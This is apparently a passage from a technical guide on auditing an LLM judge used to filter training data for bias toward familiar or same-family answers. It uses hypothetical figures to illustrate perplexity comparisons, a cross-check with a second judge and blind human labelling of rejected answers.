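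**Comparing perplexity at equal correctness.** The developer computes the judge's perplexity for each correct answer. Among A's, the median is 2.6 for accepted answers and 3.4 for rejected ones. Among B's, it is 3.2 and 4.8. The judge accepts predictable answers more often within each generator, which a preference based on authorship alone wouldn't explain. Among correct answers with a perplexity between 3 and 4, the judge accepts 84% of A's and 82% of B's, so most of the unearned gap seems to come from familiarity. If the figures had been 90% and 75%, authorship or family would be the more likely cause. Hard questions can produce both surprising answers and low scores, so the comparison should use the same questions for both generators.

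**Rerunning a sample with an unrelated judge.** A judge from a third family scores 500 random answers, half from each generator, with its pass mark set so that it accepts as many as the first judge. The two judges agree on 84% of the answers and disagree on 80. Of the 40 answers that only the first judge accepted, 25 are A's, compared with 15 of the 40 that only the second accepted. The new judge accepts 72% of A's answers and 61% of B's, an 11-point gap, down from 19 with the first judge. A difference in quality accounts for about 7 of those 11 points, and the other 4 may be noise or a preference that both judges share.

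**People can label a random sample of the rejected answers.** For answers without an answer key, this is the only step that can reveal a preference the models share. The filter rejected 6,030 of the 18,000 answers of this kind. The developer draws 300 of the rejected answers at random and mixes in 100 accepted ones so that the labellers cannot assume every answer failed. The labellers do not see which model wrote each answer or what score it received. At Yang and colleagues' rates, having three people label each of the 400 answers would cost $1,000 to $1,500 in total.

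Suppose the labellers find 90 of the 300 rejected answers good enough to train on. That is 30%, so the filter has probably discarded about 1,800 good answers, give or take roughly 300. The good answers include 22 of the 108 from A (20%) and 68 of the 192 from B (35%). B made more mistakes on the checked questions, so if the judge had applied one standard to both generators, a smaller share of B's rejected answers than of A's should have been good. The opposite result confirms that the judge held B to a stricter standard.

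The developer should then read the 68 good answers from B. If most of them use a regional dialect or begin a legal argument from an unusual point, replacing the judge may not be enough, and the developer could have people review such answers or check them against a source. If the 68 answers have nothing in common, the simplest change is to lower the pass mark and use the answer key to remove the extra mistakes where possible.
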